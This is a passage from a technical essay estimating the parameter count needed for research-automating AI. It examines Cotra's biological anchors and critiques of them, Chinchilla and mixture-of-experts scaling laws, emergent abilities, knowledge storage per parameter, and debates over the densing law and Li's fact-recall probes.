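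The requirement could also be higher, or something other than size could be the obstacle. Cotra pointed out to Filan that developers might afford the computing power and still lack the data or practice environments to train the model. Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method, but he values it for setting rough bounds and doesn't expect it to pinpoint a date. The parameter count is also best read as a rough bound.

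### How far engineers lag behind evolution

The handicap for human design is the least examined number in the derivation. Cotra put it at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. In a later comment, David Schneider-Joseph said she based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a graphics processor with the brain. He argued that most of these had little to do with AI algorithms and would have produced much the same figure 20 years earlier or later. Alexander reprinted the comment in *Open Thread 422* (2026), adding that he had not heard the point before and wondering whether everyone had missed it.

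The 2.5 orders of magnitude in his comment are the whole gap between engineered and evolved designs. The one order that Cotra adds to the brain's FLOP/s is what remains of the gap after she subtracts an allowance for the model being less capable than a person. In her interview, she described the gap as a couple of orders and the allowance as about one. With a gap of 2.5 orders, the allowance would have to be about 1.5 to leave one order.

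*How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution* contains rough calculations for the same kinds of comparison. A dialysis machine draws about 170 watts averaged over the week, while the kidneys probably use about half a watt. Solar panels convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than leaves do, but they take about 10,000 times as long to produce as much energy as was used to make them. A V100 graphics processor does about 300 times fewer FLOP per joule than the brain, or about 30 times fewer after adjustments for precision and for how the chip moves data. The typical gap is two to three orders of magnitude.

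These figures all describe the energy, weight or money a machine needs for a given performance, not the parameters or FLOP an algorithm needs for a given task. Even the graphics processor figure, which seems closest to the subject, shows only that a FLOP uses more energy on a chip than in a brain. A model could run on inefficient chips and still need fewer FLOP than a brain to write the same program.

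Schneider-Joseph slightly overstates how constant the comparisons are. A standard processor from 2000 did several thousand times fewer FLOP per joule than the V100, so the gap for computers would have looked much wider 20 years earlier. This change doesn't support the estimate, because it came from better chips and was unrelated to how well neural networks learned.

His objection leaves the handicap without support but doesn't show whether it is too large or too small. If the algorithms of 2020 had been as efficient as the brain's, the requirement would have been about 10^14 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^12 parameters. If they had been 10,000 times less efficient, it would have been about 10^18 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^16 parameters.

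### Whether brains are informative at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the whole approach, arguing that two systems can do the same job with such different designs that the computation one uses is no guide to what the other needs. He also expected some change of method to make the calculations irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's retrospective of February 2026, compares such a change to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build at any price in 1900 but people could build by 1920.

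Chess illustrates his point. Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining millions of positions a second, which no human player does, so nobody could have worked out how large a chess computer had to be by measuring the champion's brain. If the objection is right, 3×10^14 could be too high or too low by an unknown amount, so the objection is not evidence that a small model would be enough.

Cotra's best reply is a comparison with animals. If the true training requirement were ten orders of magnitude higher than her estimates, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than a fruit fly. If it were ten orders lower, they should have matched primates or large birds. Neither seemed right to her, so she concluded that her estimates were unlikely to be off by that much. Schneider-Joseph's objection has less force here because this comparison uses the AI models of the time.

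However, the test is too coarse to constrain model size much. In Cotra's formula, training compute grows with the 1.8th power of the parameter count, because a larger model needs both more training examples and more computation per example. An error of ten orders of magnitude in training compute therefore corresponds to an error of about 5.5 orders in model size. If the required model were 1,000 times smaller than she thought, her estimate of training compute would be too high by only 5.4 orders, and the comparison with animals might not reveal it. The comparison also assumes that her formula is right, which is part of what Yudkowsky disputes.

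She uses animals in the same way to explain why no model had yet learned to master new video games as quickly as a person. She guessed that the task needs a model equivalent in size to a brain between a bee's and a mouse's, because mice can learn complex behaviour and the evidence for smaller animals is less clear. That meant at least 3×10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With a horizon of one hour, training would take 2×10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. She therefore thought the lack of such a model was not evidence against the method.

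A more direct but narrow test compared bees' abilities with a neural network's ability to recognize new kinds of image after seeing a few examples. The network needed roughly 1,000 times less computation. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* warns against applying that factor directly to Cotra's forecast, because the comparison probably favoured the network. Bees also use their eyes to judge distance, follow movement and find their way home, while the network only sorted images.

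The table changes one assumption of Cotra's derivation at a time and keeps the rest. The parameter counts use her ratio of 30 FLOP per parameter per second, except in rows that change that ratio.

| Assumption | FLOP per subjective second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's central estimate | 10^16 | 3×10^14 |
| The brain does 10^13 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's low figure | 10^14 | 3×10^12 |
| The brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's high figure | 10^18 | 3×10^16 |
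| Engineers' designs are as efficient as evolution's | 10^14 | 3×10^12 |
| Each parameter does 1,000 FLOP per second | 10^16 | 10^13 |
| Each parameter does 0.1 FLOP per second | 10^16 | 10^17 |
| AI needs 1,000 times less computation than a brain, as in the bee comparison | 10^12 | 3×10^10 |
| The genome sets the parameter count | 10^16 | about 10^9 |

The last two rows rest on the weakest evidence. Even without them, reasonable choices give answers ranging from a few trillion parameters to a hundred thousand trillion. That range is too wide for the argument to rule out a model 100 times smaller than a brain.

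### The missed date and the size estimate

Alexander attributes the missed date mostly to one input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, adjusted its rate downwards, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander uses figures that John Crox compiled in 2025, which show training becoming three times as efficient each year.

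Cotra's assumptions about algorithms, spending and chip prices implied that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing the gap would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Correcting the growth rate therefore brings the date forward by about a decade, even if the model must be as large as Cotra thought.

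Faster algorithmic progress does affect size, though. Cotra told Filan that the 3×10^14 estimate applied to a model built in 2020 and that designs were improving all the time. Her formula can be used to estimate the effect roughly. If training became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2026, it would be about 730 times as efficient by the end. If all of that gain came from needing a smaller model, with less training data to match, the required size would fall by a factor of about 39, to 8×10^12 parameters. If efficiency grew by only 30% a year, the required size would fall to about 1.2×10^14. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because some improvements let a model of the same size learn faster, and others let a small model do what once took a large one.

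The higher rate also makes Schneider-Joseph's objection more serious. Over 20 years, algorithms become about 190 times as efficient if they improve by 30% a year, but more than three billion times as efficient if they improve threefold each year. A method that gives the same handicap at the start and end of such a period can't be measuring the state of AI algorithms.

Alexander defends the biological anchors themselves. He considers a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible anchor. He finds that removing all the others barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. He also thinks the anchors fit well with AI's progress since 2020 and with how much further it still seems to have to go.

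This argument supports the estimate of total training compute but gives little support to the parameter count. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a developer can use the same total to train a much smaller model on much more data. Even if transformative AI arrived after exactly the amount of training compute that Cotra predicted, the model could be far smaller than a brain.

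Alexander's case for a horizon of hours to days also conflates the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the problems it must be trained on. He rules out a horizon of seconds because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having become transformative. But Cotra expected some skills learned on short problems to carry over to long ones. Her short-horizon estimate was also about 10^31 FLOP of training, and no developer had used anything close to that, so the absence of transformative AI didn't rule out a short horizon.

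Critics of the retrospective reply that even if the extreme estimates happen to cancel out, this is no evidence that the middle ones are sound. Their main example is Cotra's evolution anchor, her estimate of the total computation done by all nervous systems in history, most of it by tiny worms. They argue that if a method can produce an estimate so remote from the question, its more reasonable-looking results are suspect too. This anchor hardly matters for model size, because it doesn't include a parameter count. The broader complaint does apply, since the handicap for human design also came from comparisons with things that are not AI.

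The critics also dispute Alexander's view that no change of method upset the forecast. From 2024, developers made models much better at hard problems by training them to reason at length before answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. Yudkowsky replies that his prediction included changes short of a complete break with existing methods. He had written that even improvements to mixture-of-experts techniques would upset the calculation if they cut costs fast enough, and he considers long reasoning a similar change. Others side with Alexander, arguing that very long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

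Long reasoning matters more for model size than either side's scorecard suggests, because it breaks the assumed link between parameter count and FLOP/s. Cotra assumed at most ten forward passes per subjective second. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each second a person would spend on the same problem makes 5,000 forward passes per subjective second. With 10^12 active parameters, it would use 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the amount she thought necessary, with 300 times fewer parameters than she estimated.

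## How performance rises with the number of parameters

Developers can also study model size without reference to the brain. They train many small models that differ in size and in the amount of training text, measure how well each one predicts new text, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They use this formula to predict how a much larger model will perform before they pay to train it.

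The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Before each token of a test text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one tenth gives 2.3. A model's overall loss is the average per token over a large amount of text.

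### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding tables. When they gave the models ample text and training time, the loss closely followed this formula, where N is the number of parameters:

L = (8.8×10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling a model's parameters multiplies its loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. The network's shape made little difference. A wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48, so a single number can describe a model's size fairly well.

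Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times as large and less than twice as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

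Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were too large for the compute used to train them. They traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and a run reaches its best loss only if this schedule matches its length. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took some readings partway through, when the loss was higher than a shorter run with a matching schedule would have reached. These readings made it seem better to spend most of any extra compute on larger models.

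Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size in three ways, and each time found that parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

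Their scaling law has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens.

The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and found that the original formula fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding made the error worse.

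| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants implied that the best use of compute at Chinchilla's scale was about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with their other two methods.

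### How much loss is left for size to remove

The next table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla, a model with a trillion parameters, and a model of the size Cotra estimated from the brain. Each is trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Parameter term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×10^10 | 1.4×10^12 | 5.9×10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
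| 10^12 | 2×10^13 | 1.2×10^26 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |
| 3×10^14 | 6×10^15 | 1.1×10^31 | 0.0044 | 0.0035 | 1.825 |

Increasing the parameter count from 1 trillion to 300 trillion reduces the parameter term by only 0.028 nats, or about 1.5% of the total loss. If the formula holds at that size, a well-trained dense model with a trillion parameters predicts text nearly as well as a model of any size could.

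A small average gain could still matter a great deal for research. If the whole 0.028 nats came from one token in every hundred, the model would give each of those tokens about 16 times the probability it gave before. In a proof or a program, those tokens might be the steps that everything else depends on.

The formula may also fail at 3×10^14 parameters, which is about 19,000 times the size of the largest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that a scaling law is a local description of the experiments behind it and should not be read as a universal theorem.

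The remaining gain depends heavily on E, the floor, which nobody can measure directly. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor and predicts that the same 300-fold increase would reduce the loss by 0.49 nats, although they expected the curve to flatten eventually. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), from Amazon, fits a newer law to mixture-of-experts models. For a dense model, this law has a floor of about 0.50 nats, and the same increase would reduce its main size term by about 0.21 nats. The three groups used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable, but the range of predicted gains, from 0.03 to 0.49 nats, shows that a good fit on small models is weak evidence about very large ones.

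### The best size for a training budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes C = 6ND floating-point operations, and the best amount of text is about D = 20N. Substituting the second formula into the first gives C = 120N², so the best model size for a given amount of compute is N = √(C/120).

With 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the best model has about 9×10^11 parameters and is trained on 1.8×10^13 tokens. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model trained with more compute than that was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

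Compute grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times the compute. Under these rules, a model with 3×10^14 parameters needs 6×10^15 tokens and about 10^31 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the compute in the previous example. Cotra's estimate for the shortest training horizon was also about 10^31 FLOP.

People may not have written enough text to train a dense model with 3×10^14 parameters. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text at about 3×10^14 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 10^14 to 10^15. The estimate already allows for training on the same text several times. The model would need 20 times the central estimate and six times the top of the interval. The central estimate would be enough to train a model with about 1.5×10^13 parameters.

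A developer could still train the larger model, with 3×10^14 parameters, on the available 3×10^14 tokens of text. This would take about 5×10^29 FLOP and, by the corrected formula, reach a loss of 1.832. The model with 1.5×10^13 parameters would reach a loss only 0.008 nats higher, using the same text and a twentieth of the compute. Epoch AI similarly calculates that making models larger without more text eventually stops helping, after gains equivalent to those from about a hundredfold increase in compute.

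Developers can also train models on images and video, and on text that other models generate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that these sources will provide enough data for training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Such runs would still use far less than 10^31 FLOP.

A model of the compute-optimal size reaches a given training loss with the least training compute, but a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. For example, a model with 5×10^11 parameters could match the trillion-parameter model in the table by training on 5.5×10^13 tokens instead of 2×10^13. It would need 38% more training compute, but generating each token afterwards would take half as much compute. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 1.6×10^11 parameters could not reach that loss with any amount of text, because the parameter term alone would be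 too large.

Developers now routinely choose smaller models and train them longer. Running a model can cost more than training it when millions of people use it, and *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives the surge in demand after ChatGPT as a major reason for this choice. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about ten times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. A model's size therefore reflects what its developer expects to spend on running it as well as what the task requires.

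### Scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models

The scaling laws above use only one parameter count, but a mixture-of-experts model has two, total and active. Its training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens. Researchers relate the two counts by the model's sparsity, roughly the share of its parameters that it leaves unused for each token.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple, 2025) trained models at many levels of sparsity with the same compute. As sparsity rose, the best total number of parameters went up, the best number of active parameters went down, and the loss fell. The extra parameters let the model store more, and using less compute per token let it train on more text.

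Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon confirmed this pattern with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. Sparser models had a lower loss, up to the sparsest they tested, in which about 98% of the parameters were inactive. In practice, hardware limits sparsity, because a cluster training a very sparse model spends so much time moving data between chips that it completes less useful arithmetic per day. On four servers, the sparsest design could not finish its planned training in five days. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* presents another 2026 scaling law in which total parameters are also the main influence on loss. A tenfold increase in total parameters lowers the loss by about 11%, while greater sparsity raises it slightly.

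These results imply that a sparse model can reach a large total parameter count with much less training compute. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. A model with the same proportions and 3×10^14 total parameters would have 1.1×10^13 active ones. Training it on 20 tokens per active parameter would take 1.5×10^28 FLOP and about 2×10^14 tokens, which is within Epoch AI's estimate of the available text. Training it on 20 tokens per total parameter would still take 4×10^29 FLOP and 6×10^15 tokens.

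The choice between those two ratios may depend on what the model is for. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many small models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the number of experts and how many ran at once. As they added experts, the models kept getting better at trivia questions and at choosing plausible endings for short passages. On school maths problems, the models improved up to a point and then got worse, even though their loss on ordinary text was still falling.

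The number of active parameters and the number of training tokens per total parameter predicted success at maths better than total size did. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active parameters did better, and performance peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter. Because the amount of training text was fixed, each added expert left less text per parameter. The decline in maths performance as experts were added may therefore come from a shortage of data, and might disappear in a longer training run.

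More computation at answering time might also help sparse models, but the evidence conflicts. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, and that writing out intermediate steps helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. Nakamura and colleagues tried both more computation at answering time and further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but neither removed the gap between remembering and reasoning. Both groups worked with models far smaller than the leading ones.

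Total parameters are probably the better guide to how many facts a model can store, while active parameters matter more for working through a problem. A model with a brain-sized total parameter count would therefore not necessarily reason as well as one with that many active parameters.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Even with an accurate forecast of the loss, a developer doesn't know what the model will be able to do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues identified many tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, after which scores rose quickly. They called these abilities emergent. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the examples. If research ability were emergent in this sense, there could be a definite minimum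 size for it, and models just below that size might show no sign of the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time produces a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy per token it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Accuracy per token can therefore improve steadily while the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Many of the reported jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit.

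This makes progress easier to forecast, but usefulness still jumps. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to score research, because one wrong token can stop a program from running and one false step invalidates a proof.

A later review of research on the internal workings of models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in a model's internal representations during training.

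*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) examines how such a jump happens. It uses Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at many points in training, and compares ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size started from different random parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but only some runs of the smaller models learned the task.

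In a typical training run, the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size. The jump came when the model learned which parts of the earlier text to use. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the improvement.

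They also trained a tiny one-layer model on an artificial puzzle for which they knew the correct attention pattern. Without help, the model learned in sudden steps after long periods without progress. When they nudged its attention towards the correct pattern, it learned smoothly and almost at once. The model already had enough parameters, and the difficulty was finding the right values for them.

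These tasks are very simple and the models very small, so the results may not carry over to designing experiments. But they show that a model of a given size can fail because of bad luck or poor training. Testing only one model of each size could therefore overestimate the minimum size needed.

### Reading a minimum size off the curve

To find the smallest model that can do a task, a developer would need to know what loss the task requires and then solve the scaling law for the number of parameters. Nobody knows how low the loss must be to automate research, and even if they did, the resulting estimate of model size would be very uncertain.

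A small error in the loss floor E can greatly change the number of parameters required. With unlimited text, the corrected formula gives a minimum of 1.6×10^11 parameters to reach 1.878 nats, the loss of the trillion-parameter model in the table. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E. With the other constants unchanged, lowering E by 0.03 reduces the minimum to 5×10^10 parameters, while raising it by 0.03 increases the minimum to 1.2×10^12, more than 20 times as many.

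The target would also depend on the model's design, since Nakamura and colleagues found that models with the same loss can differ in maths ability. And the curves move as developers improve their data and methods. On the *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, a test of specialist knowledge, a tenfold increase in size added 7.6 percentage points for dense models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and about 14.8 for those in the next generation, Qwen3.5. A minimum size calculated from the Qwen3 curve would therefore have been out of date one generation later. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) attributes much of the increase between generations to better training data and methods, though it can't rule out other differences between the two families.

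A scaling law is still useful for comparing sizes within one family of models that share a design and a training method. It can show that the next tenfold increase in parameters will bring little, or that more text would help more than more parameters. But only tests of actual models on research tasks can show whether research requires 3×10^14 parameters or whether 10^12 would be enough.

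## Which abilities fit into smaller models over time

The number of parameters needed for a given test score tends to fall as developers improve their data and methods. It can probably fall further for tests of skills than for tests of facts, because a network can compress a skill far more than a list of unrelated facts.

There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model that memorized each pair's sum separately would have to store about 11 million bits. A model that learned the skill of adding would need far fewer bits, and it could also add numbers it had never seen.

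No procedure can work out the year a university was founded. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI company Pine AI, calls such facts incompressible. Li (2026) calculates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model that can only place the year between 1500 and 2025 must store about nine more bits to know it exactly. Better training methods can't remove those nine bits, so a model needs more storage to know more such facts.

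### How much a parameter can store

To measure this storage, researchers train models on random data because they know exactly how much information it contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) made up people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender. These facts amount to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

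In one study, researchers wrote facts out as English sentences in varied wording and trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on them. To calculate how many bits each model had stored, they measured how far its total loss on the words that carried the facts fell below that of a model that had to guess. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The network's depth and width hardly mattered, and even models without feed-forward layers reached about 2 bits per parameter. The models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had done more than memorize sentences.

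Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that every sequence contained 704 bits and there were no patterns to learn. As they added sequences, the amount a model memorized rose and then levelled off at its capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization.

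How many bits a model stores per parameter depends on the task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorized random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is the most relevant to research, because their models learned facts from ordinary sentences and could use them afterwards.

### How many facts fit into a trillion parameters

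At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10^12 parameters could store 2×10^12 bits, enough for the six facts about each of 42 billion people, or about 250 billion facts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store them for 76 billion people. Landauer estimated that an adult remembers about 10^9 bits, which would fit into 500 million parameters at 2 bits each.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested less favourable conditions. The last column of the table applies their rates to a model with a trillion parameters, 2,000 times as many as the largest models in their main experiments.

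| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | People a model with 10^12 parameters could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 | 42 billion |
| The same, in a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts | about 1.5 | 32 billion |
| The same, with parameters rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 15 billion |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | 21 billion |
| Each fact appears 100 times, and seven-eighths of the text is junk | about 0.05 | 1 billion |

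Junk text is so damaging because it takes up capacity the model could use for useful text. Marking useful passages with a special token, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced this loss of capacity from twentyfold to twofold. The model learned on its own to prioritize storing information from the marked passages.

A real model with a trillion parameters is unlikely to come close to the figure in the top row. Each biography in this experiment is roughly 70 tokens long, so showing a model 42 billion of them 1,000 times each would take about 3×10^15 tokens, ten times Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text. For rare facts, the limit may be how often they appear in the training text rather than how many parameters the model has.

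Common knowledge takes up much less space. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could store. They based this on a word count of about 20 billion and did not measure the knowledge itself.

### The densing law

Models seem to need far fewer parameters for the same skills than they used to. The best-known estimate of how fast this requirement is falling is the "densing law", which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. For each model, they estimated how large a model from a reference family would have to be to get the same test score, then divided that size by the model's actual size to get its capability density. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2.

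Across 29 open-weight models, the model size needed for a fixed score halved about every 3.3 months, a twelvefold reduction each year.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rate is this fast. In *Sanity-Checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence, who give only their first names, call the densing law very suspect. They object that the reference models were tiny and built in-house, and that Xiao and colleagues failed to control for obvious confounding factors and made statistical choices that exaggerated the significance of the result.

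They also ask why the law is based on parameters rather than compute, since developers may just be using more compute to train smaller models. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer can halve the size of a trillion-parameter model by using 38% more training compute, without any improvement in methods.

Li accepts the law for skills, but his own example suggests a slower rate. He writes that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on the MMLU exam questions. That is a tenfold reduction in three years, so the size halved about every 11 months. If it had halved every 3.5 months, the figure Li uses for the law, 56 million parameters would have been enough.

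### How fast training becomes more efficient

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which avoids the objection about overtrained small models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that this compute fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) combined many tests into a single scale of ability, to compare models that had no tests in common, and estimated a fall of about sixfold a year.

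That same month, Aaron Scher argued for a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*. He looked at which models from 2023 to 2025 reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. He described this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Scher measured how little compute later developers needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had, and he included gains from the training that follows next-word prediction. Those developers have an advantage because they know the goal is achievable and can train on text written by the earlier model. A method that lets them catch up with 60 times less compute won't necessarily make a developer at the frontier 60 times more efficient.

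These rates imply very different model sizes for research. If all the gains from 2020 to 2026 went into making the model smaller, Cotra's estimate would fall to about 8×10^12 parameters at threefold a year and about 8×10^11 at sixfold, fewer than Kimi K3 has. This calculation assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for everything a researcher needs, including factual knowledge.

### Testing whether rare facts take less space

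Li tested the assumption for facts in April 2026. If facts are incompressible, a new model should store no more of them than an old model of the same size.

His test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly the easy ones. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. The remaining 97 were mostly written by hand. One of the easiest questions asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which body of water a small Russian river flows into.

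Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing size. The smallest has 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that could answer it, and the seventh tier contains the questions that none could answer. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, because such questions were often ambiguous.

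In the first version, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. Li plotted the scores of 89 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of their size. The plot was close to a straight line, with scores rising 14.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size explained 92% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the prediction was typically off by a factor of 1.6.

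For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 79% of the variation and active parameters 51%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this gap is partly an artefact, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, too narrow a range to show much of a trend. But they agree that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters stores about as many facts as a dense model of the same size. This supports the earlier evidence that total parameters determine how many facts a model can store.

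Li then added release dates for 96 open-weight models published between September 2023 and April 2026. At a fixed size, scores changed by −0.10 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to +0.08. If the densing law applied to these facts, scores would have risen by 1.17 points a month. Even at the top of the interval, the gain over all 31 months would only match that from making a model about 1.5 times as large, whereas the densing law implies a gain equivalent to making it several hundred times as large.

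Other tests show the contrast between facts and skills. At a fixed model size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, by 0.6 on MMLU, and by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Developers published these scores themselves, and only ten models had one for SimpleQA.

Letting a model reason at length before answering also did little to help it recall rare facts. It raised scores by an average of 2.2 points across 27 pairs of models and made no difference on the hardest tier.

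### The reanalysis

To test Li's result, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code, allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the models Li had used to sort the questions, and changed the scoring. The time trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero throughout, far below the densing law's prediction. They add that this doesn't refute the densing law in general, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover recalling facts.

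Li's estimates for closed models proved less reliable. He extended his line beyond the open-weight models to find the size that matched each closed model's score, which gave about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence found two problems that greatly affected such estimates.

One problem was that Li's code raised every negative tier score to zero, although his paper said it did not. Small models tend to guess, so they should have had negative scores on the hard tiers. Raising those scores to zero made small models look better and the line relating score to size too flat. Without this step, the score for models with under a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the score for those with over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. A tenfold increase in size then added about 28 points instead of 14.7, so a high score implied a smaller model than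 before.

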